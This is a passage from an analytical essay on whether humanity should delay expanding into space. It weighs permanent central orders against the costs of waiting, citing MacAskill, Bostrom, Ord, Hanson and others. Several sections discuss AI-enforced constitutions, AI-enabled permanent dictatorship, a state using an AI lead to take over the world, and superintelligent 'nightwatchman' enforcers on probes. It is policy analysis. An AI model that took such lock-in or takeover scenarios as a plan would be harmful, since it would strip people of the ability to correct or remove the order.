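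4. The AIs that do the daily work will change as they learn, so the rulers regularly reload the original and use it to check that the others still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret it.

This arrangement could leave a central order unable to give up control even if its people wanted to. Suppose the founders forbid independent colonies and their great-grandchildren change their minds. In an ordinary state, the great-grandchildren could amend the constitution, or soldiers and police could refuse to enforce it. If machines built to follow the original text enforce the ban, perhaps nobody could lift it. Careful copying would also preserve any mistake in the original, as it would in a probe's blueprint.

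The proposal depends on the rulers first giving the AI the goal they intend. If they failed, the copies and checks would preserve a different goal, and the resulting order might be just as permanent even though nobody had chosen it. The rulers could also include an amendment procedure or an expiry date, which the machines would then enforce too.

Two or more countries could use the same method for a treaty. Each would need to verify that the others' military and police machines followed the agreement. MacAskill thinks countries might welcome some such treaties, because they would avoid the losses of war. A permanent central order could therefore begin as a voluntary agreement between equals.

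#### Rulers and successors

A ruler who never died would have no succession problem. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind or training an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the leadership, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing would be less extreme but could also keep the same people in power indefinitely. It would give them a selfish reason to entrench themselves, because they would enjoy the benefits for much longer.

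Rulers who did die could choose successors more carefully. Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance of ordinary citizens to make much difference, since regimes with committed leaders could already control the public. The danger to the regime comes from hidden sceptics within the party, and he suggests brain scans or genetic tests might one day find them. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, his 5% estimate falls to 3% if parents are free to choose, and rises to 10% if governments regulate the technology extensively.

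MacAskill thinks the people of a permanent dictatorship would be more likely to support it than to secretly hate it, because the makers of artificial minds could choose what those minds want. Such a regime wouldn't need terror or even much surveillance. Caplan also accepts that a docile population might make totalitarian rule less violent.

The same technology could end moral progress even without a dictator. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral views change in a similar way, parents who designed children to share their values would stop the process. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake a religious or political belief. A democratic world government with such citizens could hold free elections for a million years without electing anyone who wanted to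 give up central control.

Technology can also work against rulers. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc organize and learn about the outside world. Caplan concedes that technology's future effects are hard to predict. Still, such tools would threaten a global regime less, because its people would have no outside world to learn about.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers don't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably stay in power for ten years. During that time, its leaders find ways to make another twenty years very likely, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period of power gives them the means to secure a longer one.

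The table illustrates this with invented probabilities. Each term is twice as long as the one before. In one version, the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each term. In the other, the chance starts at 10% and halves with each new term.

| Terms completed | Total years in power | Chance of lasting this long if the risk stays at 10% | Chance if the risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|
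| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |
| No limit | forever | 0 | 81% |

If the risk stays at 10% per term, the government is certain to fall eventually. If the risk halves each time, the chance of ruling forever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

Most of the danger to the government comes early. Once it has survived the first three terms, its chance of lasting forever is about 98%.

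The longer terms matter too. A government with ten-year terms and a constant 10% risk of falling in each one would have only about a 0.003% chance of surviving for a thousand years. If each term were instead twice as long as the last, the same risk per term would leave it a 12% chance of surviving for ten million years. Such a government would eventually fall, but perhaps long after the decision about expansion had stopped mattering.

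The assumption that the risk keeps halving may be wrong. Rulers can learn to prevent the threats they know about, but there may be others they can't anticipate. If some threat kept the risk from ever falling below 1% per term, the government would eventually fall. Technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent, would remove one source of surprises, but any rivals would still be another.

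Well-meaning people could also start this process. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have done something like it. Their liberal values have survived in the Constitution for about 250 years, and might last much longer if the country leads the development of AI and then uses it to enforce them. People with good values could think it reckless not to entrench them, since a fascist regime might otherwise take over one day.

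The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. The first few renewals of a temporary authority could make it impossible to remove, even if it looked harmless, or was harmless, at the time.

### The defence of a minimal singleton

Bostrom argues that a singleton could be democratic and so minimal that it hardly disturbed its inhabitants' lives. It wouldn't have to ban new ways of living in advance, because it could step in later if one turned out to be dangerous. People could then try many things that a divided world might have to avoid.

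In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from global totalitarianism better than today's system does. Caplan replied that any world government will begin democratically, and that the danger is what it might become once no free country is left outside it. Bostrom also suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan doubted that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. MacAskill is much more worried about such a takeover, because he expects AI to speed up its own development so much that even a small lead could become decisive. If he is right, a democratic singleton might prevent a worse one.

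One of Caplan's readers, Herb Kahler, argued for a planned world democracy. Another reader objected that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would find this easier if nobody could leave. The Cato Institute similarly warns that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet". Kahler replied to the other reader that would-be dictators usually need a foreign enemy to justify their powers, and a world government would have none. It would also have police but no army for a dictator to take over.

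Kahler's point about the army is doubtful for a government that has to prevent space launches. To make everyone wait, it would have to detect any group secretly building a self-replicating probe and be able to stop it by force. Its laws might cover nothing except launches, but its inspectors would need access to every large laboratory and factory, and no group could be strong enough to resist them. A later government could use the same powers for other purposes. **A singleton can have very few laws and still need an enormous amount of power.**

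Bostrom's argument also gives a reason to doubt that a singleton could let go later. He wants a singleton because only a power without competitors can control evolution, and he says that a stable one would have to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution. Releasing independent colonies would create the competitors it was meant to prevent, so a civilisation that adopted a singleton for this reason would have the same reason to keep it forever.

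In his plan for expansion, the singleton would keep control by giving all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. As technology improved, the colonists would check their descendants more strictly, so the chance of disobedience would approach zero.

Checking new colonies for obedience could work well if the checks improved quickly enough. Suppose the number of colonies triples every generation, and each new colony has a one-in-a-million chance of being disobedient. After 24 generations, about 280,000 colonies would have been disobedient. If that chance instead halved every generation, the chance of even one disobedient colony would be about 6.5%. These figures count only failures at founding, and a colony could still become disobedient later.

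If a singleton waited until it could guarantee its own stability, it could then expand without giving up control. The result would be a civilisation spread across the stars but still centralised. In that case, the first premise of the asymmetry argument is true only if "disperse" means spreading out in space.

Bostrom concedes that a central order risks permanent oppression. His defence shows that such an order could be good, and perhaps stay good for a very long time. It gives much less reason to expect that the order would dissolve itself when asked.

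### When the asymmetry reverses

In the earlier illustration of option value, with no rival launches, waiting was better than launching only if q, the chance of permanent entrenchment, was below about 30%. That limit fell to 21% if a permanent order would be as bad as a disastrous launch. Caplan's 25% estimate for a world with one country is above the lower limit, but it isn't quite the same quantity as q. He counts only totalitarian governments, whereas q also includes mild ones that never let go. He also counts regimes that last a thousand years but not forever, which q excludes.

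Whether q is high depends mainly on whether each term in power makes the next one safer. Suppose an authority has only a 50% chance of surviving its first term, but the risk of losing power halves with every term after that. Its chance of lasting forever is about 29%, almost the limit in the example. An authority with a constant 10% risk in each term is much more secure at first, but its chance of lasting forever is zero.

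The authority's initial strength is therefore a poor guide to q. Better guides are whether its leaders can choose their successors, whether its enforcers could refuse an order, and whether officials can see or escape to societies outside its control. Mortal leaders, human enforcers and independent countries all leave the authority at some risk of losing power. An authority that controlled only launches would preserve more of these checks than a world government would, though it would still need a great deal of power. q would be highest if one group controlled an AI-enforced constitution, had no rivals and could set its own end date.

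The asymmetry argument also depends on which kind of dispersal people want to prevent. A few independent settlements around the Sun would be close enough for governments to negotiate with, trade with or, at worst, blockade, but an AI-enforced world government might be impossible to dismantle. If people had to choose between these, the asymmetry would reverse, and keeping options open would favour allowing the settlements over creating the government.

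A launch of self-replicating probes towards distant galaxies might be as permanent as any government, so that case would not reverse the original argument. If only a permanent central order could prevent the launch, either choice would rule out the other, and people would have to compare the two futures directly. The argument works best when the launch is irreversible and people can still remove the authority that delays it.

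## The price of waiting and the power needed to wait

The asymmetry argument assumes that delaying expansion is worth what is lost by waiting, and that someone can impose the delay on everyone. Both assumptions are necessary even if people can remove the authority that imposes the delay.

### Astronomical waste

Stars emit energy that nobody uses. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential human lives are forgone as a result. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If people built computers around every star and ran simulated minds on them, these could support about 10³⁸ human lives per century. Each second of delay would therefore forgo about 10²⁹ lives. Even with only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss would be over ten trillion lives per second.

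These numbers seem to call for expanding as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay costs only a thin slice of a very long future, while extinction costs all of it. If that future would last a billion years, one percentage point more chance of reaching it is worth ten million years of delay. (As EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, later authors often use the phrase for the cost of failed or flawed expansion, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

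This conclusion holds on any view that values additional good lives, however many already exist, and doesn't heavily discount the future, so it doesn't depend on strict utilitarianism.

Bostrom counts as an existential risk anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. This would include a central order that never allowed expansion, so staying at home isn't necessarily safe in his sense. If a delay made such an order one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would be as great as that from ten million years of waiting.

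### What a delay costs in galaxies

The accelerating expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, within a radius of 16.5 billion light years. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

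3 × 1/(16.5 billion) = 1 in 5.5 billion,

which Ord rounds to 1 in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies per year.

| Length of wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | everything outside our own group of 55 galaxies |

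A thousand years of reflection would put about 3,000 galaxies out of reach, which is a vast loss but a tiny fraction of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved the quality of what people did with the rest by more than one part in five million. Waiting can even increase the territory people reach. If engineers used the time to make probes 1% faster, the gain would offset a delay of about 160 million years.

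The shares are nearly the same for any probe speed above 2% of the speed of light. A civilisation that wanted only the Milky Way would lose no territory to cosmic expansion, because gravity holds the galaxy together. It would still lose starlight, but Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of the matter's mass as energy. If future engineers can do this, or something like it, the starlight lost during a wait will hardly matter.

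Ord calculated his figures assuming that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it grows denser, it could tear the universe apart in a finite time, and waiting would mean losing more. If the acceleration stops, there may be no limit on how many galaxies people can reach.

The earlier illustration of option value assumed a 5% loss from waiting. On Ord's figures, losing 5% of the reachable galaxies would take about 280 million years, so the illustration greatly overstated the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Correcting this makes little difference, because even if waiting lost nothing, the highest acceptable chance of permanent entrenchment would rise only from 30% to 32%.

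### Catastrophe, rivals and people who want to leave

The galaxies lost each year are probably the smallest part of what a civilisation could lose by waiting. If it waits in one place, it could die there. Ord compares a civilisation spread across many independent settlements to a species, which can outlive any of its members.

Suppose that staying around one star adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century, which wider settlement would remove. Over a thousand years, the added risk is about 0.1%, or 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost by waiting that long. Over a million years, it is 63%. The lost galaxies would matter more than the added risk only if that risk were below about 1 in 50 million per century.

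Only the risk that interstellar settlement would remove counts against waiting. Habitats elsewhere in the solar system could protect people from an asteroid strike on Earth while they postponed interstellar launches. These habitats would give much less protection from a war or a hostile AI that could reach all of them, though colonies around nearby stars might not be safe from these threats either.

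Other civilisations could also take territory during the wait. Bostrom notes that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will settle much of it before we arrive. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects us to meet aggressively expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, if we last that long.

Suppose that we and the aliens both expand at almost the speed of light and would meet about a billion light years from here. If we set out a million years late, the meeting point moves half a million light years towards us, and we lose roughly 0.15% of the volume we would otherwise have settled. That is a small share, though several times what we would lose to cosmic expansion in the same period. A civilisation that never set out would lose everything beyond its own borders, and perhaps its home as well.

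A civilisation couldn't safely wait until it saw aliens coming. If they started a billion light years away and expanded at 99% of the speed of light, their frontier would be only 10 million light years away when the civilisation first saw any sign of them. Ord adds that they could hide by postponing visible activity in each galaxy they settled. Whether their arrival would be a loss depends partly on what they did with the territory.

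Some of the harm from waiting falls on people alive today. A person-affecting view holds that we have duties to people who exist or will exist, but no reason to create additional happy people. Bostrom argues that anyone who holds this view should care more about speed, because people alive now benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

He was writing about delays to technology in general, though, and a pause in launches needn't slow medicine. If researchers learned to stop ageing, people alive today might outlive a thousand-year pause. They would lose much more if the pause also restricted AI, robotics or advanced manufacturing because people could use these to build probes.

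Making people wait also takes away their freedom to leave, a loss that counts of galaxies or lives don't measure. The people most eager to go may be those who most dislike the central order. One of Hanson's readers compares a permanent ban on leaving to North Korea's restrictions on emigration, which some people still evade, and asks what kind of tyranny could prevent every escape forever.

### The most optimistic group decides

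A single launch of self-replicating probes would end the wait for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even well-meaning people who judge independently will act too often if any one of them can act for all. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits.

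One example is the grazier Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, N actors each estimate the value of an initiative whose true value is V. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and each actor goes ahead if their own estimate is positive. If V is negative, the probability that a given actor wrongly goes ahead is

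p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is the same formula as for a fleet of probes in which one fails to stop. The table assumes normally distributed errors and measures value in units of their standard deviation, so the value of a launch worth −1 falls below zero by the size of a typical error.

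| Number of actors | Launch worth −1 | Launch worth −2 | Launch worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90% | 13% |

More time can have the same effect as more actors. If ten groups each made a fresh judgement once a century, they would make a hundred judgements in a thousand years. A launch worth −2 would then have a 90% chance of going ahead, even though each judgement had only a 2% chance of being wrong in this way. Waiting a thousand years would lose relatively few galaxies, but it would require everyone to show restraint for a long time.

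The model assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same mistaken theory, adding more actors would make less difference, but they might all be wrong at once.

#### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias if everyone did the same. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but they may still disagree, and sharing the evidence is sometimes itself the dangerous act.

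Actors who can't communicate can still correct their own estimates by asking what the launch is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of two actors should go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. With four actors using that threshold, the chance that someone makes a launch worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%.

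People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would vote for it. Voting works very well in the model. A launch worth −1 goes ahead 58% of the time when five actors each decide alone, but only 3% of the time when they vote and respect the result.

Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic actor would decide. If ten groups each had a veto, a launch worth +1 would have an 82% chance of being blocked. A rule designed to prevent premature expansion could therefore block expansion long after it had become a good idea.

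In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. This shows that scientists can voluntarily pause their work, but these scientists were a fairly small profession, waited less than a year, and expected to resume.

All these remedies depend on people who want what is best for everyone and are willing to defer. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case in which five countries are considering a project that would affect the whole world, and one of them wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A group racing for territory would have even less reason to respect a vote. National laws don't solve the problem either, because the country that thinks most highly of the project is the most likely to allow it.

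#### Is the curse really a curse?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support more conformity. Dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses their admission against the proposal.

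The historical record is also a poor guide to irreversible launches. When a maverick's invention fails, other people can usually abandon it, so a society can tolerate many failures for each success. Once someone releases a self-replicating probe, others may be unable to stop it.

Another LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in all collective action, because actors who allow for their own fallibility behave more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, but doubt that real people can do the necessary reasoning. Whether a probe is launched depends less on average caution than on the caution of the least careful group that can build one.

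### A government that could stop every launch

If voluntary restraint isn't enough, someone has to stop the launches by force. If an authority has a 99% chance of stopping any given attempt, its chance of stopping all of a hundred attempts is only 37%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one.

Hanson explains why a government with this much control might never allow a launch. Human organisations have long been growing in size and scope, and he thinks much stronger global governance is likely within a few centuries. People will probably want it to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Artificial life could make these problems more urgent by greatly speeding up natural selection.

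Independent colonies would threaten all these policies. A colony could let its population grow rapidly, adopt values that people at home found repellent, or outcompete industries that the government had restrained. Independent colonies would also lower the central rulers' status. The rulers could try to control the colonies, but a ban on colonisation would be much easier to enforce.

All of these reasons would still hold if people learned more about probes. A government created to give humanity time to think could conclude that expansion would be safe and still forbid it to protect its policies at home. Hanson accepts that a ban would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met expanding aliens, but he doubts that a danger perhaps a billion years away would outweigh more immediate concerns.

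Hanson expects the great conflict of the future to be between such authorities and rebels trying to escape them. If he is right, the wait would last only if the authorities stopped every escape, and each attempt would give them a reason to tighten their control.

His argument is about what rulers would be tempted to do, so it doesn't prove that a ban would last. A government might lose power, or its citizens might come to value expansion more than the policies that expansion threatened. But his argument does mean that the fourth and fifth premises of the asymmetry argument are in tension, because the more reliably an authority can make everyone wait, the harder it is to make that authority stop, and the loss from waiting forever isn't small.

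### Must a world government come first?

A LessWrong post on world government and the settlement of Mars records a conversation between two members of a local discussion group. Its author fears that competition will force people to give up everything they value except economic success, and believes humanity needs a "gardener", either a superintelligent AI or a world government, to prevent this. The author argues that if people leave Earth before they have one, communication delays will split them into competing factions forever.

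The other speaker replies that large organisations decay without competitors, so a world government might survive without being competent or kind. They would prefer a coordinating body above many small states that competed fiercely, though ideally only in economics, culture and sport. The author then concedes that preventing everyone from settling Mars would itself require a global gardener, because whoever got there first would gain an advantage. The proposal therefore can't be a way to wait for a world government.

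One commenter makes the same objection and adds that it may not matter whether people settle other worlds before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. The AI could still bring the scattered colonies under one order afterwards, even if they had become a thriving interstellar empire.

For Mars, the commenter is probably right that people could wait to form a government. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach it, while European empires governed colonies months away by ship. Mars might fight for independence, but slow communication wouldn't make it ungovernable.

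Distant stars are much harder, because the AI would have to catch colonies that were still spreading and then persuade or defeat them. It might succeed if it were far more capable than anything the colonies had, but they could be developing AI of their own. The same commenter suggests that if our AI met an alien one and star systems were easier to defend than to attack, each side would keep the stars it reached first. The same reasoning applies to human colonies with advanced AI.

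Another commenter points out that a government with a monopoly on force still has to detect people who break a rule before it can enforce it. Soviet planners had plenty of force, but they couldn't stop factories from reporting goods that didn't exist. A world government might have similar trouble finding every workshop that could build a probe.

### What the law requires today

No existing authority has the power to make everyone wait. The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every country that can launch into space has joined. It makes each state responsible for the space activities of its private companies. Governments must authorise these activities and supervise them continuously (Haqq-Misra, 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*). They keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch and are liable for damage those objects do to other states or their citizens. They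 must also let other states inspect their installations in space, after reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis.

The treaty doesn't require any state to refuse permission for an interstellar launch, or to ask other states first. It leaves all states free to explore and use space, according to a summary by UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs. States can't claim sovereignty over other worlds, but the treaty doesn't necessarily forbid them from building settlements or using local resources.

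Since each government licenses its own companies, the most permissive government can decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. A company might also launch from a country that hasn't joined the treaty, although Haqq-Misra thinks this is unlikely and would have political repercussions. States that have joined can withdraw or ignore their obligations. He expects the major spacefaring states to resist any new international body with authority over them, and doubts that a new treaty would attract enough of them to matter, though he treats both as working hypotheses.

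It is also unclear how a government could supervise a one-way interstellar probe for centuries, especially if the company that built it had better technology than the state. Liability would deter the company even less, because the probe might not damage anyone else's property until long after the company, and perhaps the state that licensed it, had ceased to exist.

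## Arrangements between central control and free expansion

Nobody can currently make every group on Earth delay expanding into space, and an authority strong enough to do so might never let anyone leave. Several writers have therefore proposed ways to begin expanding while someone keeps the power to correct the expansion. Some proposals rely on ordinary politics, which works only while people are close enough to vote, argue and inspect one another's factories. Proposals for settling distant stars put the power to make corrections in machines or in the settlers' own minds.

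### Rules that expire

MacAskill's proposals come closest to something governments could adopt today. In his essay for Forethought on making the future better, he recommends that major new laws and institutions include a reauthorisation clause, so that they expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. The limit could also be an amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would help if AI compressed decades of change into months.

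His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

He suggests restricting early claims to resources in space. Governments could ban ownership above a certain quantity, require several countries to approve a claim, or settle for looser norms. Some rules could take effect only when a threshold is reached, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's. Any new space law could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or permit it only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks such a clause would meet little resistance now, because officials consider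 rapid expansion so unlikely. For the same reason, he expects only a few years' warning before rapid expansion starts. Without new rules, he thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", and he doubts that the world will choose to delay.

Temporary rules leave almost everything open to change, but a temporary ban on launches is dangerous because one lapse might be enough for someone to launch. If a ban needs renewing every 20 years and has a 90% chance of renewal each time, it has a 35% chance of lasting 200 years and about a 0.5% chance of lasting a thousand. Even with a 99% chance at each renewal, it has only about a 60% chance of lasting a thousand years. But if renewal is practically certain, the ban is permanent in practice, like many states of emergency.

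A better design might apply the expiry date to the body that enforces the ban and leave the ban itself in place. Governments would then have to replace that body regularly, without deciding each time whether to allow launches.

### Handing out space in stages

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Most of the material on space is in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept it out of the main text because they feared that policymakers in Washington would find auctions for galaxies strange.

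The supplement suggests distributing 10% of space resources at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. It also considers making people wait before they can sell their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on LessWrong, reports both ideas but objects to the scenario's ending, in which wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent ownership of galaxies. The post compares this to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled the companies.

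The post's author would forbid people to sell their shares at all. The author also suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years first, and each further shell of 1,000 light years later, so that people could correct mistakes in the rules between rounds. A reader replied that people could copy themselves to claim more in later rounds, and the author suggested counting all of a person's copies as one person.

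Later rounds can correct only the shares that nobody has received yet, but long delays put galaxies out of reach. If each stage after the first century took ten times as long to arrive as the one before, the last 10% would be distributed after 10 billion years. On Ord's figures, a civilisation that stayed at home until then would have lost about 80% of the galaxies it could once have reached. To avoid that loss, somebody would have to set out early and hold the territory for its future owners, but might decide to keep it.

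A reader of Forethought's nightwatchman article suggests practising in the solar system first. At each step, people would receive ten times as many resources and see what happened before taking the next. About nine steps would bring each person to their share of a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. People would learn which arrangements fail while they could still reach one another within hours.

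### A federation of worlds

Crawford wrote *Brightening the Skies* in answer to Deudney, who thinks humanity should give up settling other worlds even if it became technically possible. Crawford agrees that colonies might go to war, perhaps by steering asteroids into inhabited planets. But he blames this danger on the lack of any authority above sovereign states, which already makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change hard to deal with on Earth. He argues that if people built the institutions they need on Earth, they could also govern space.

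He would begin by strengthening the United Nations or founding a World Space Agency. Eventually he wants a federal world government limited to problems that no local or national government can handle. As in the US Constitution, a balance of powers would reduce the risk of dictatorship.

This reply to Deudney is only partly convincing. Good institutions on Earth may be necessary for peace in space, but settlement adds distance and cultural divergence that those institutions would not have faced before. Crawford cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who argued that Americans had a shared identity before they had a shared state, and that a world community would likewise have to precede a world state. Crawford hopes that seeing Earth from space will encourage what the economist Barbara Ward called "a patriotism for the world itself". Such patriotism might mean little to people born on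 Mars and even less to people born near another star.

A working federation could reverse more than most of the other arrangements could. Voters could change its laws, courts could overturn its decisions, and member worlds could amend its constitution. All of this requires communication, and Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A radio signal can travel between any two planets in the solar system within hours, but it would take more than four years to reach the nearest star, about 17 times Kohler's limit.

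Federation therefore suits the solar system much better than the galaxy. Even within the solar system, a faction that captured the federal government would also control its inspectors and whatever force it used to prevent wars.

### Expansion without independent societies

A government that could not rule distant settlers might send only machines, which would collect energy and materials at other stars and bring them home but would lack the equipment to found a self-sufficient settlement. The government would then directly control how people used the resources, and would not have to rely on settlers to keep the values they left with.

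The obvious disadvantage is that transport takes energy and time. Sending a cargo home at a tenth of the speed of light takes energy equivalent to about 0.5% of its mass, even with a perfect launcher and no allowance for braking. The trip could be worthwhile if engineers learned to extract 5.7% of the cargo's mass as energy by dropping it into a black hole, a possibility Ord mentions. Above about a third of the speed of light, however, the launch would use more energy than the cargo could supply. At a tenth of the speed of light, cargo from 100 light years away would take a thousand years to arrive.

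The government could reach more stars by letting the mining machines copy themselves, but this would bring back the original problem of recall. A fleet of Marinko's mother-factories, which can't copy themselves, would be slower but much safer.

Resource missions also leave everyone under the same central order, which would become enormously richer while nobody could settle beyond its reach. They don't protect people from a disaster at home, and they might strip other systems of materials that later settlers would need.

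#### Stone's options

In 2026, Stone returned to the problem of disasters that spread across a galaxy, and argued that they become close to inevitable when space contains many independent actors powerful enough to cause one. Making these actors less powerful, less independent or less numerous would therefore reduce the danger. Stone's estimate of the chance that the danger is real varies from day to day, between 20% and 70%.

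One option is to limit how much any society may own, so that none has enough energy to cause a disaster. The limit has to be well below the dangerous amount, because societies could combine their resources. If triggering vacuum decay took the output of 100 stars, two societies with 50 stars each could do it together, but with a limit of one star each, 100 societies would have to conspire. A limit on resources also wouldn't prevent dangers that need little energy, such as self-replicating weapons or an idea so harmful that learning it can bring down a civilisation.

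Someone also has to enforce the limit. An enforcer with far more resources than anyone else could stop a society that grew too large, but it might become corrupt, change its values or cause the disaster itself. Neighbouring societies could instead agree to act together against offenders, but a few of them might decide that the limit was foolish and pool their resources. Stone quotes a suggestion for monitors with little power, which would alert others to dangerous projects and immediately delete their records of everything else.

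Another option is to make all the colonies behave in the same predictable way, for example by running every star system with the same AI program. The chance of a disaster would then be close to either 0 or 1, depending on whether the program was safe. A civilisation could also fill other systems with machines that harvest energy or produce happy experiences, without creating independent societies that could cause trouble.

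The most unusual option is for people to live in virtual worlds that machines maintain, with no means of affecting anything outside. Stone thinks this could be close to the best possible future if digital minds can be conscious, though the philosopher David Pearce denies that they can be. Whoever controlled the machines could correct almost any mistake in these worlds, but could also do almost anything to the inhabitants, who would have no way to resist.

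Stone doesn't choose between the plans, to avoid helping to lock one in, but hopes that humanity reaches "viatopia", a condition from which people would very probably go on to achieve an excellent future, perhaps after a "long reflection" in which they face little danger and can take their time. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) objects that both ideas sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. It argues that markets and democratic institutions could keep correcting errors even after advanced AI and space colonisation had transformed the economy. This argument supports relying on ordinary politics wherever it still works, but is less helpful for dealing with a society thousands of light years away that has stopped trading with other societies or never wanted their advice.

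### Laws that settlers inherit

Bostrom's plan, described earlier, relies on colonists who inherit a desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. He treats enforcing law over cosmic distances as "at root a technical problem".

Whether anyone could later correct such an expansion depends on its basic laws. If they require colonists to follow amendments from home, the central government can change the laws wherever its messages still arrive. If the laws are fixed, nobody can change them, because the colonists' makers would have ensured that they never wanted to, even though they might have the physical means.

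Checking each generation for obedience would not reveal a mistake in the original laws. If the first colonists had a slightly wrong idea of what obedience meant, the checks would preserve that mistake, as error correction preserves a flaw in a probe's blueprint. A singleton could therefore wait until it was certain that colonists would obey and still send them out with bad laws.

Bostrom himself warns that minds change as they learn and enhance themselves. He was discussing how ruthless competitors might arise, but the desire to obey would have to survive the same changes, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could be certain of obedience.

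### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's proposal of August 2026 would send an enforcer with settlers without trying to change what they want. Its name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The AI 2040 supplement briefly mentions the idea as a way to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Forethought also credits an earlier version to Parrack, who had long opposed serious space governance for fear of lock-in and tyranny.

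Forethought's starting point is that punishment after the event can't work between galaxies. Neighbouring galaxies might not hear of a conquest for millions of years, and would then have good reason to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to someone else. The proposal therefore puts an enforcer in every settled system, under these rules:

- Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman.
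- The nightwatchman stays powerful enough to overcome anyone in the colony. It watches large-scale industry and makes sure that any new superintelligent AI either shares its aims or can't interfere.
- It lets another probe leave only if that probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys any rules against wasteful racing.
- It enforces a narrow code against seizing others' property, destroying the universe and causing suffering on an astronomical scale.
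- It updates the code on instructions from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote or the discovery of a new danger.

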